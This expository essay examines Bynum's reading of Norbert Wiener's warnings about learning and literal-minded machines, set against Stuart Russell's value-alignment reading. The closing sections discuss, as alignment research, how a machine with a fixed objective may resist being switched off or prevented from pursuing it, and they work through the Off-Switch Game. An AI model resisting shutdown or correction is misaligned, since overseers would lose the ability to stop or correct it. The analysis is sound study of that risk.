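# Terrell Ward Bynum on Norbert Wiener's Warnings about Learning Machines and Automation

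## Wiener's learning machines and how Bynum came to write about them

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the science of communication and control in living things and machines. From 1948 until his death, he also published warnings about automatic machines. He wrote at first about their effects on work and power, and later about machines that learn and machines that carry out orders to the letter. Philosophers paid these warnings little attention for decades. Terrell Ward Bynum, an American philosopher born in 1941, brought them back into academic ethics from about 2000, and reads them mainly as warnings about human values and responsibility. Researchers in artificial intelligence, including Stuart Russell, cite some of the same passages as an early statement of the value alignment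 problem, the problem of making a machine's goals match what people really want.

### The gun and the steersman

Wiener finished high school at eleven, took a mathematics degree at Tufts at fifteen and had a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. Along the way he studied some biology, and some philosophy with Josiah Royce. After the doctorate he went to Cambridge to work with Bertrand Russell. Bynum tells this story in the opening chapter of van den Hoven and Weckert's *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*.

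Cybernetics grew out of military work. By the early 1940s, warplanes had become too fast and agile for gunners to aim at by eye and hand, and Wiener joined the engineer Julian Bigelow in designing a control system for anti-aircraft guns, according to The New York Review of Books. A shell takes time to reach a plane, so the gun must aim at where the plane will be. The system therefore had to observe the plane's path, predict how it would continue, then aim and fire, all without human intervention. Wiener treated the path as a statistical series and looked for the prediction rule with the smallest error. His simplest measure of error was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual positions.

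Wiener took the name of the new science, cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. A steersman sees the bow drift, moves the rudder, sees what the movement did and corrects again. Engineers call this feedback, which means using information about the results of past actions to correct the next one. *In Man's Image*, a Time news report on the new science, gave the thermostat as a familiar example. Wiener's own examples often involved the body. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pointed out that an artificial leg restores support but not sensation, so the wearer cannot adequately sense where the knee and foot are and walks unsurely on rough ground. He proposed putting pressure gauges in the joints and sole, which would pass their readings to healthy skin through vibrators.

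Wiener's warnings appear in four texts. The first is *Cybernetics* (1948), to which he added a chapter on learning machines for the second edition in 1961. He also wrote a companion for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and revised it significantly for the 1954 edition, which Bynum considers better and more complete on computer ethics than the first. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, came from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. The last text, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), is a short book on cybernetics and religion that grew from lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris. Its preface is dated August 1963, which may explain why Bynum sometimes gives 1963 as the book's year.

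### What *Cybernetics* warned of

Wiener finished the introduction to *Cybernetics* in Mexico City in November 1947. In it, he wrote that a fast computer's input and output did not have to be numbers. Engineers could connect the computer to thermometers and photoelectric cells for input and to motors for output, and it would then serve as the nervous system of an automatic factory. He thought such factories could be built as soon as people put the kind of effort into them that had gone into radar during the war. He saw this as a power "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil", and wrote that the thought had come to him long before Nagasaki.

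The evil he described was mostly economic. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no pick-and-shovel labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The coming one would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener argued that machines have most of the economic properties of slaves, and that whoever competes with slave labour accepts the conditions of slave labour. He did not know whether relieving people of disagreeable tasks would turn out well, but he was sure that it should not be judged by the market, and he wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling.

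Wiener took his views to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the American union federation, who listened sympathetically but could do nothing further. He thought suppressing the new techniques would be useless because it would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers, so he decided to make sure that a large public understood them. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his later autobiography, where he describes this decision as a turn from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity. He saw "a very slight hope" that the good in cybernetics would outweigh the power it gave to the unscrupulous.

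The workers in Wiener's account lose their living because machines do what an employer wants cheaply and reliably, not because the machines do anything unexpected. He mentions Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who imagined machines ruling over people, but immediately returns to labour. The later worry, that a machine might do something its makers had not intended, required something more.

### A machine that learns checkers

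The ingredient was learning, and in his 1961 preface Wiener traced it back to the anti-aircraft work. A mathematician could supply the gun's predictor with statistics on how planes fly, but a computer could also gather them from the planes it observed and improve its predictions as it went.

Wiener defines learning machines in *God and Golem*. A system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule learns if that rule changes in a way that tends to improve the system's performance, as judged by a fixed criterion of merit.

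Games suited Wiener as examples because the winner is clear. Some, such as ticktacktoe, are too simple to be useful, because a player who knows their complete theory has nothing left to learn. Checkers might in principle have a complete theory too. A perfect player would choose the best move against the best reply, and so on to the end of the game. Wiener thought no human could do this, and that it was not obviously the best policy against an opponent with limits. His example was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel of International Business Machines (IBM) described in 1959, which plays more as people do, using rough judgements of what makes a position good.

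In Wiener's account, the program works in two modes. While playing, it scores each legal move on several features, such as the squares it would command, the mobility of its pieces and the number of pieces on each side. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. A machine that did only this would have what Wiener calls a rigid personality. Moves alone reveal much of a player's character, as they do in chess by post, and the same trick would work every time against an opponent with fixed weights.

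From time to time, though, the program stops playing and reviews its past games. It counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as perhaps one half, and looks for the weights that make the features best match those results. Then it resumes playing with the new weights. Wiener illustrates the change with two sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces, 9:4:4 and 10:3:2. He gives no moves with them, so the feature values below are invented.

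| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total at 9:4:4 | Total at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 19 |
| Move B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 23 |

At the old weights move A scores 9 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 25, and the machine plays it. At the new weights it plays B. The reason is easy to find in hindsight. The two moves are equal in mobility, so mobility doesn't affect the choice. A is three points better on pieces and B is one point better on command, so A scores higher only when three times the weight for pieces exceeds the weight for command. This is true at the old weights (12 against 9) but not at the new ones (6 against 10). Nobody told the machine to change its choice. The programmer picked the features, the method of adjustment and the aim of winning, and the machine used the record of past games to adjust the weights.

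In the *Science* article, Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines were markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. At chess they played a fair amateur game. In *God and Golem* he adds that Samuel's program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel was by his own statement no expert and could win again after some further instruction and practice.

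Wiener used the episode to answer people who said that a machine can produce only what its designer put into it. He argues that Samuel would easily have beaten the program if he had foreseen all of its new habits. But a lost game does not by itself prove that the program had picked up a habit nobody foresaw, because a program with fixed weights might also beat its author by calculating faster and making fewer mistakes. The changing weights are better evidence. Samuel knew exactly how the program would revise them, but he could not have said which move it would choose a week later without working through the games himself.

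Wiener thought the method could extend beyond games to any task with a clear, objective test of success. Without such a test there is nothing to learn, which he illustrated with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. He thought war and business were enough like games for people to formalize them, and he suspected that some people already had. The 1960 article centers on the problem that a test of success can be clear and still not match what anyone wants.

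### Bynum and the founding of computer ethics

According to Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), he came to the field through a workshop that the philosopher Walter Maner gave in 1978, not through Wiener. Two years earlier, while teaching medical ethics, Maner had noticed that cases often raised new questions when computers were involved. He proposed a separate branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology" and called it computer ethics. Bynum developed his own university course in 1979. As editor of the journal *Metaphilosophy*, he devoted an entire issue to the subject in 1985. Its lead essay, James Moor's "What Is Computer Ethics?", became a classic of the field.

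Bynum wrote his doctoral dissertation on Aristotle's theory of human action at the City University of New York in 1986. He then became professor of philosophy at Southern Connecticut State University, where he set up the Research Center on Computing and Society. Judging by the reference list of his *Norbert Wiener and the Rise of Information Ethics* (2009), he came to Wiener late. The first of his papers on Wiener listed there dates from 2000 and shares its title with a keynote address he gave in Melbourne the year before. More followed in 2004 and 2005, now with the phrase "automatic age", which he borrowed from Wiener to describe the society that computers and automatic control would bring. He kept his interest in Aristotle, and in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* he calls the foundation of Wiener's ethics "very Aristotelian", while granting that there is no evidence that Wiener drew on Aristotle.

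Bynum claims throughout these papers that Wiener founded computer ethics. He bases this chiefly on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he finds an account of the purpose of a human life, principles of justice and a method for settling cases. His dates for the founding vary, understandably, since no single event marked it. *A Very Short History* puts it in the early 1940s, during the work on the gun. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computer and Information Ethics*, gives the mid-1940s, and another of his short papers gives the late 1940s and early 1950s.

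Bynum acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Wiener apparently did not see himself as creating a new branch of ethics and never gave it a name. When Maner named the field in the 1970s, he did not know of Wiener's work on it. An earlier version of the entry, *Computer Ethics*, makes the more modest claim that the field has its "roots" in Wiener. It says that no discipline of that name existed from the 1940s through the 1960s, and that when one developed in the 1980s, its members essentially ignored him.

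Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, starts the ethics of the computer age with professional conduct rather than with Wiener. He begins with the codes that computing societies drew up for their members and the campaigning of Donn Parker, who collected cases of computer crime. Wiener appears later, alongside the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker, as someone who warned of artificial intelligence before it had a name. Müller cites Bynum on this point, so he has not overlooked the case for Wiener, but he thinks the field became established when ethics entered computer science degrees, because that created jobs for teachers and demand for textbooks. He also thinks that Deborah Johnson, who wrote the first textbook, probably used the name "computer ethics" before Maner did.

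Much of the disagreement is about what "founded" means. Wiener has a good claim to have founded the field if that means working through its problems in print before anyone else, and Müller says nothing that damages this claim. But Bynum's own evidence shows that Wiener didn't start the line of work that later people took up, since Maner began without him and Bynum learned the subject from Maner, so "forerunner" would fit the facts better. Van den Hoven and Weckert credit Bynum with first bringing Wiener's importance to the attention of people interested in the ethics of information technology. If they are right, most of Wiener's influence on the field has come through Bynum's papers, half a century after Wiener's books.

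## Bynum's reading: people stay responsible for what machines decide

Bynum's reading starts with the human body. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued that an ant's rigid body limits its intelligence, while the human body lets people learn and study for about half a lifetime. Bynum takes these passages to mean that the purpose of a human life is to flourish as a being that perceives, learns, reasons and adapts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he makes choice central, describing people as "intelligent, decision-making beings in charge of their own lives". Talents differ, so one person may flourish as a nurse and another as a soldier or a musician.

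If choosing is part of a good life, Bynum's reading matters even when machines choose well, because people who let machines choose for them still lose something.

Wiener had to defend the idea of purpose against the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in the universe as a whole increases until nothing new can happen. According to Bynum, he answered that living things and machines reduce disorder in their own part of the universe, and that the end is too far off to make human purposes unimportant. He compared people to passengers in a shipwreck, who need not lose their decency and values.

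### Four principles of justice

Wiener states what he calls "great principles of justice" in a chapter on law, and Bynum names them. The Principle of Freedom requires that each person be free to develop their human possibilities fully. Under the Principle of Equality, what is just between A and B must stay just when A and B change places. The Principle of Benevolence calls for a good will between people "that knows no limits short of those of humanity itself". The fourth, by Bynum's count, is the Principle of Minimum Infringement of Freedom, which allows the community and the state only as much compulsion as they need.

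Bynum connects these principles to his account of flourishing. Freedom comes first because the purpose of a life is to realize one's possibilities. Equality follows because everyone has the same purpose, and benevolence because people are freest when they look out for one another.

Wiener claims less for the principles. He observes that ideas of justice have varied as widely as religions, and doubts that anyone can justify them "by any higher sanction than our moral code itself". Writing from a liberal outlook rooted mainly in the West, he offers only what he and those around him consider necessary, and he takes the wording from the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. He does not derive the principles from human nature here. Bynum's connection is still reasonable, since Wiener writes of "possibility" in both places, but Bynum relies on it heavily. In the Stanford Encyclopedia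 of Philosophy he argues that the principles give Wiener a reply to ethical relativism, the view that no moral foundation holds for all societies. Yet on the page where Wiener states the principles, he concedes much of the relativist's case.

Bynum also finds a method in Wiener's work. In a short essay on the foundation of computer ethics, Bynum sets it out in five steps:

1. Identify the ethical question that a technology raises.
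2. Clarify any vague terms.
3. Apply the society's existing laws and customs if they fit.
4. If they don't, revise them in the light of human purpose and the principles of justice.
5. Settle the case by the revised rules.

Anyone who gets along in a reasonably just society can do this, Bynum thinks, without training in philosophy.

The steps are Bynum's reconstruction. He grants that Wiener went straight into his cases without commenting on method, borrows some of the vocabulary from James Moor, and changes the order of the steps from one paper to another. But the concern with clear terms does come from Wiener's chapter on law, which gives the example of land treaties between Native Americans and white settlers. The Native Americans, who had no notion of land as private property, meant to grant hunting rights, while the settlers believed, on the kindest interpretation, that they were getting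 full ownership. Wiener saw no chance of justice in a bargain that the two sides understood so differently.

### The automatic factory

Bynum considers the automatic factory Wiener's most fully worked out ethical case. In the 1954 edition, Wiener describes a car plant in which a computer directs the assembly line with a program, or "taping". As in *Cybernetics*, instruments and motors link the computer to the work, and the computer uses feedback from the instruments to correct what it does. For work that needs a human hand and eye, Wiener suggests leaving smooth metal lugs on each car frame as reference points. A photoelectric device, perhaps guided by spots of paint, would bring a drill close to the lug, and contact with the lug would set the drill's final position.

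Wiener expected machines to take over much office work too. Cost figures would pass directly from the assembly line to a computer, and punched cards would replace many letters. "The machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", he writes. He expected corner groceries and garages to escape, because small or varied jobs would not repay the cost of the equipment and its programming. Larger firms would not escape, he thought, because a computer good enough to control a factory might cost only a few thousand dollars. He guessed the change would take ten to twenty years, or less than five if another major war came.

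Wiener feared that owners would take a quick profit and get out before the crash reached them. The unemployment that followed would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Bynum does not apply the four principles to the factory one by one, but they clearly bear on it. People who cannot earn a living have little chance to develop their possibilities. An owner who thinks it just to keep all the gains would still have to think so in the dismissed clerk's place. Right after stating the principles, Wiener adds that they forbid anyone in a strong position to force through "a sharp bargain by duress". Bynum leaves this sentence out of his lists, though it may fit the factory best, because a worker who competes with a machine has to accept whatever terms the owner offers. The limit on compulsion also protects owners, since a law that shields workers should restrict owners no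 more than necessary.

Automation could also help people flourish. Wiener thought the end of repetitive factory work might give people the leisure they need for full cultural development, but he worried that the results would be as trivial as most radio and films.

According to Bynum, Wiener wanted union leaders, managers and public officials to deal with these problems before they happened. Bynum's best evidence is a 1959 interview in which Wiener said that the new machines would greatly increase the responsibility of planners and organizers, because they would make it possible to do things nobody had thought of doing before. Wiener thought people became more responsible as machines took over more of the work.

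The 1954 chapter ends without a definite plan. Wiener reports that he had taken part in two large meetings with business managers, many of whom recognized a duty to use the machines for people's benefit. He did not feel "as thoroughly pessimistic" as he had in 1950. In *Ethical challenges to citizens of ‘The automatic Age’* (2004), Bynum summarizes this by saying that Wiener "had become optimistic that his warnings were being heeded", which is rather more positive than Wiener's own account.

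### Machines that decide

The factory computer takes over people's work but follows a policy that people gave it. In a short section of "Norbert Wiener's Vision" called "Ethics and Non-Human Agents", Bynum turns to machines that learn and decide for themselves. His examples, all from Wiener, are the checkers and chess programs and a war-games machine that the United States government used to teach military planning and tactics.

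Bynum explains that such machines can learn in two senses. A machine may record what it has done and use the record to adjust what it does next. It may also record how well its program guided it and then rewrite the program, as Samuel's checkers program did when it revised its weights. The rewriting matters for responsibility because someone who has studied the program knows the rule by which the machine acts only until the machine changes that rule.

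Wiener thought that a machine with the same structure as a human body would have the same intellectual capacities. He doubted that anyone would build one, because the parts available to engineers were too bulky to replace billions of neurons, but he did not rule it out. Bynum's argument applies even to a program no cleverer than one that plays checkers, because the question of responsibility arises once a general or a manager acts on its decisions.

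Bynum claims that Wiener ruled out ever trusting machines to make critical decisions in people's place. He suggests that machines that make decisions need "something like a code of ethics" in their programs, and warns that a machine able to learn might alter the code its builders gave it. In the 2004 article he also credits Wiener with seeing "even in 1950" that the world would need a real robot ethics, as opposed to the fictional laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, though the passages he quotes in support come from 1954 and 1964.

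### The Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

Most of Bynum's evidence for these claims comes from the last pages of chapter X of the 1954 book. Wiener complains there that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He tells of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about its mechanism and hardly at all about the music. Wiener feared that people like this would accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. So far, this fits Bynum's description of Wiener as a writer concerned with human values.

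Wiener then distinguishes two types of game-playing machine and names them after stories. A machine of the Monkey's Paw type cannot learn and is "completely literal-minded", like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's tale that grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. A machine of the Bottled Djinnee type, named after the angry spirit that a fisherman releases in the *Arabian Nights*, can learn. Like the spirit, it need not make the decisions people would have made, or ones they would accept.

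Bynum quotes what Wiener says about both types of machine but leaves out the stories. Where Wiener wrote "the machine like the djinnee, which can learn", Bynum replaces the djinnee with an ellipsis. The warning about learning machines is still mostly clear without its story. The warning about machines that cannot learn is harder to follow, because a reader who doesn't know the story of the monkey's paw is unlikely to know what "literal-minded" refers to. The father in that story suffers because he gets exactly what he asked for, but Bynum introduces the warning with his remark about a code of ethics, which makes the machine's problem seem to be a lack of moral rules. A literal-minded machine would follow a code of ethics just as literally, so whoever wrote the code would have to word it more carefully than the father worded his wish. In the 2004 article, Bynum omits the sentence about literal-minded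 machines.

The programmed code is Bynum's interpretation. Wiener asks people to examine the laws of a machine's action beforehand and know that it will act "on principles acceptable to us". A code might be one way to meet this demand, and Bynum fairly hedges with "something like", but Wiener does not propose one in these passages.

Wiener comes closer to it eight pages earlier, in a passage that Bynum does not use in either paper. Wiener distinguishes there between a preference, which makes a machine favour some behaviour without ruling out the rest, and a constraint, which permanently fixes part of its behaviour. If designers let a chess machine learn without building in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. With the rules fixed, it can still learn tactics. By this distinction, a learning machine could alter a code of ethics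 that its designers had installed as a preference, but not one installed as a constraint. Such a constraint would be difficult to write, since acceptable conduct is far harder to specify than a legal chess move.

Bynum's claim that Wiener ruled out ever trusting machines with critical decisions is too strong. Wiener warns against letting a machine decide our conduct "unless" people have first examined how it acts. He also writes that someone with a sense of tragedy will not calmly transfer the choice of good and evil to a machine "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice". Bynum replaces the opening of this passage with "[A person should]", which turns a description into a rule. Even that rule only forbids people from giving up responsibility when they hand over the decision.

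In the chapter on factories, Wiener was content to let a machine decide in one case. Some plants are too dangerous to hold many workers, and an emergency there could be extremely serious. Wiener wants people to work out the response in advance and put it on tape, rather than leave it to "the excited judgment of somebody on the spot". Oil-cracking plants and many chemical works, he says, already did this. Few decisions are more critical, but this one meets his conditions because people have settled the policy beforehand and can answer for it. Bynum mentions these dangerous factories in the 2004 article, but only to say that fewer people would be there to get hurt.

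Bynum's case is stronger for learning machines. A person can examine a fixed program once and rely on the result, but inspecting a learning machine today does not settle what it will do after another year of experience. Wiener does not say what would be enough to justify trusting such a machine. But Bynum is right that Wiener holds people responsible for what it decides. Wiener says people cannot throw their responsibility onto a machine, "whether it can learn or not", because they will still face the consequences. He says much the same about bureaus, armies and corporations, which he calls machines of flesh and blood.

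### What Bynum takes from *God and Golem*

Bynum thinks Wiener's ethics also includes using machines to do good, and most of what "Norbert Wiener's Vision" takes from *God and Golem* is about this. Bynum quotes Wiener's advice to leave to people what belongs to people and to computers what belongs to computers, and his call to study systems that combine the two. He also quotes Wiener on prostheses, which may replace a lost part of the body or add one that people never had, such as a ship's propeller, which works like an artificial dolphin's tail.

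Wiener had worked on such devices himself. The 1954 book describes a "hearing glove" for deaf people, which would divide the sounds of speech into frequency bands and pass them to the fingers as vibrations. Wiener reports six errors in eighty repetitions in an early trial with a vocabulary of twelve words. He also describes an artificial lung that would be controlled by signals from the patient's own weakened breathing muscles. He hoped that patients using it would not forget how to breathe, which could happen in an ordinary iron lung. These devices fit Bynum's account of flourishing well because they extend what people can do and leave them in control.

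*God and Golem* also contains passages on machines that carry out a goal exactly as stated. Bynum does not use them in "Norbert Wiener's Vision" or in the 2004 article, and neither reference list includes Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*. The 2004 article does quote *God and Golem* on war games, where Wiener suspects that formal models of war may already be guiding policy on when to press the nuclear button. Bynum concludes from this that people must not let machines make decisions for which human judgement is crucial. He does not ask whether the people who set up the game had defined winning correctly.

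Others in computer ethics did notice the 1960 article. John Weckert placed the article directly after Bynum's 2004 paper in his anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007). In his introduction, he highlights Wiener's demand that the purpose people put into a machine be the one they really desire, and compares it to later work on designing technology around human values.

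## The alignment reading: a machine may achieve the wrong goal

The demand that Weckert highlighted is the conclusion of an argument, and Wiener gives the premises in the same 1960 article. He rejects the common assumption that people can always step in and change a machine's policy. He grants that they may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but "later" may be long after the machine has finished its task. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

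1. People often tell a machine only part of what they want from it.
2. The machine acts so fast that they cannot understand and check what it is doing in time.
3. Once it has acted, they cannot undo the result.
4. So before they start the machine, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire", and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Incomplete instructions are common and usually do little harm. A customer who orders a table and forgets to mention its height will probably notice before the carpenter cuts the legs. In *God and Golem*, Wiener explains that people normally get what they want through feedback, by comparing their progress with what they expected. He writes that this feedback "goes through us", so people can turn back before it is too late. They lose that chance if designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches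 its final goal.

If a machine is faster at a task than the people watching it, they lose the chance to stop it in time, even if it is no cleverer than they are. Wiener compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about their position. A switch within reach does not help people who lack the information to know when to use it.

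The harm a mistake does depends on whether people can undo the result. If they can, they may restate the goal and start again, as someone does after losing a game of checkers.

### The broom, the bottles and the war game

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy has orders to fill a water barrel. He remembers part of his master's incantation and uses it to make a broom fetch the water, but he doesn't know the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning when the master returns. The boy can see what is going wrong, and a charm to stop the broom exists, but Wiener points out that he might still have drowned while looking it up in his master's library.

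In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gives no figures, so suppose that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. After 180 days, it has 720,000 unsold bottles. An owner who counted the stock weekly would have found 28,000 after the first week and could have slowed the line. The owner loses money because the factory has the wrong goal and he learns of the surplus too late, even though the factory isn't especially fast and all its machines work properly. A better goal is also harder to write than it looks, since a factory told to maximize bottles sold could do so by selling them below cost.

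In "The Monkey's Paw", a wish causes harm that nobody can repair. A father wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer, as consolation after the factory's machinery has killed the son. The parents wish their son back, hear his ghost knock at the door, and use the last wish to send it away. Wiener writes that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". To be safe, the father would have had to rule out his son's death, which few people would think to do when asking for money.

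In 1960, Wiener also listed the story of the fisherman and the genie among tales of magic that grants wishes literally, but it fits badly. The genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him, so the fisherman's trouble has nothing to do with how he worded a wish.

Wiener's most serious case is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and people would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the country. In *God and Golem*, Wiener says the machine will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the programmers write survival into the definition of victory.

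He did not expect them to write the definition well. No one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so no one was an expert on such a war. Those who gave the lowest estimates of the damage could also present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies had an interest in believing them. On this account, a goal can be wrong because someone forgot something or because someone benefits from leaving it out.

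All of these cases are imaginary. They make the argument clear, but they are not evidence that machines behave this way.

### Why learning does not cure literal-mindedness

In 1954 Wiener described only machines that cannot learn as literal-minded. He worried that learning machines might make decisions people would not accept. Ten years later he expected literal-mindedness from automation in general, and "in particular" from devices that learn.

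He does not explain the change, but his definition of learning explains it fairly well. A machine learns by changing its method to score better on a fixed criterion of merit. Samuel's checkers program kept revising its weights, but a win always counted as 1. Playing more games made the program better at winning, but it could not have learned from them that its opponent would have preferred a friendly draw. The two dangers of 1954 therefore combine in one machine, which may find methods nobody foresaw and use them to pursue the goal exactly as stated.

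Wiener also explains why this old danger would become urgent. People have always understood their own purposes only partially, but this did relatively little harm while their tools were too weak to carry those purposes very far. They could plan a few steps, see what happened and plan again. The designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee all the steps at the start, and Wiener expected the penalties for poor foresight to grow enormously as automation spread.

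### A handle, a failsafe and a critic

Wiener's simplest remedy is to let a person take control from the machine. He writes that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control" when it headed for a tree. The handle works because the passenger can see the tree. Wiener's comparison with ataxia implies that it would be much less useful to someone watching a machine whose plan they could not follow.

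Engineers also try to make machines fail harmlessly. For example, it is better for a failing pump to empty itself than to explode. Wiener approves of such failsafe devices where people understand the danger, but thinks they have very little value against unrecognized dangers, which "do not bear a label on their face". He says the technique may be necessary but is certainly not sufficient. Failsafe devices on every machine in the bottle factory would not have prevented the loss, because no machine broke down.

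Wiener's most developed remedy was a human critic, and his example was translation. A game has a rule for winning, but Wiener knew of no set of rules for a good translation and did not expect linguists to produce one soon. He considered a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates it back. A person who knows English must still judge whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original, as it should be, and a translation might pass this test and still be poor.

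Wiener therefore proposed that an expert translator teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine might eventually need only "a refresher course now and then", though the office would still employ a linguist whose judgement people could trust. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let a human critic choose among them before the text was finished. Wiener wanted the same arrangement in medicine, where a machine might pick out facts for a diagnosis and the doctor would complete it. He thought that a machine left to follow a closed, permanent policy in medicine would sooner or later cause many deaths.

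The critic is more useful than the handle or the failsafe device because people can often recognize what they want without being able to define it. It suits translation, where the expert can reject a bad sentence before anyone acts on it. A critic would not have helped much with the nuclear machine, since no one had the experience to judge its exercises.

### Russell and the standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies Wiener's conclusion to the whole field of artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that researchers have always counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell calls this the "standard model" and also finds it well outside AI, where control engineers minimize a cost function,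 statisticians minimize a loss, and economists design policies to maximize welfare or profit. He credits Wiener with pointing out the model's drawback in a 1960 paper, which Russell calls "prescient but little-known".

Russell quotes Wiener's conclusion but cuts the middle of the sentence, where Wiener says that people cannot interfere because the action is too fast and irrevocable. Russell gives a different reason. He imagines a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objective, and in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) adds that such machines may act in advance to prevent anyone from stopping them from achieving that objective. The 1960 article partly supports this. Wiener compares the machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master, and says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But Wiener's full sentence also applies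 to machines no more intelligent than a bottling line, which is easy to miss in the shortened version.

Russell's lecture slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, place the quotation beside King Midas under the heading "Value misalignment". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold as well. The father with the monkey's paw wanted something reasonable and got it by terrible means, but Midas's wish was wrong in itself. He would have seen this if he had considered how he would eat. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) uses his name for what happens when someone gives an advanced AI a badly thought-out prompt.

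Russell's modern example in *Human Compatible* is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which is usually designed to maximize the probability that a user clicks. Russell argues that the software does this better by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by learning what they like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If he is right, a learning machine has found a method that its designers did not intend. Russell also blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, but the mechanism alone is not enough to establish that much larger claim.

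Russell does not think people can avoid the problem by writing better objectives. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that no one could include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. He took the title of his chapter in Brockman's anthology *Possible Minds* (2019), "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's sentence. He restates Wiener's demand, adding "otherwise we're toast", in Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, a clip from a seminar on the book.

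Wiener told people to make sure they put the right purpose into the machine, but Russell thinks they can never be sure and wants people to stop giving machines fixed purposes.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes machines that try to achieve people's objectives without knowing exactly what those objectives are. Such a machine starts with a range of guesses and narrows them by observing what people choose, request, permit and leave alone. In a passage Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because he means how much people want anything "from pizza to paradise" and is not proposing to install a moral code.

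The off switch shows why it is useful for a machine to be uncertain about its objective. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with any fixed objective, even fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models the problem as a simple game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human either allows it or presses the switch. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

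Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, an informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

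Waiting is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Even if the robot is fairly confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. The advantage of waiting has shrunk from 6 to 2, and it disappears when the robot is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never loses by leaving its off switch alone, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

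The calculation assumes that the human judges correctly. If she instead makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e* to the doubtful robot and 9 − 11*e* to the confident one.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human | Waiting is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | about 43% of the time |
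| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11*e* | about 18% of the time |

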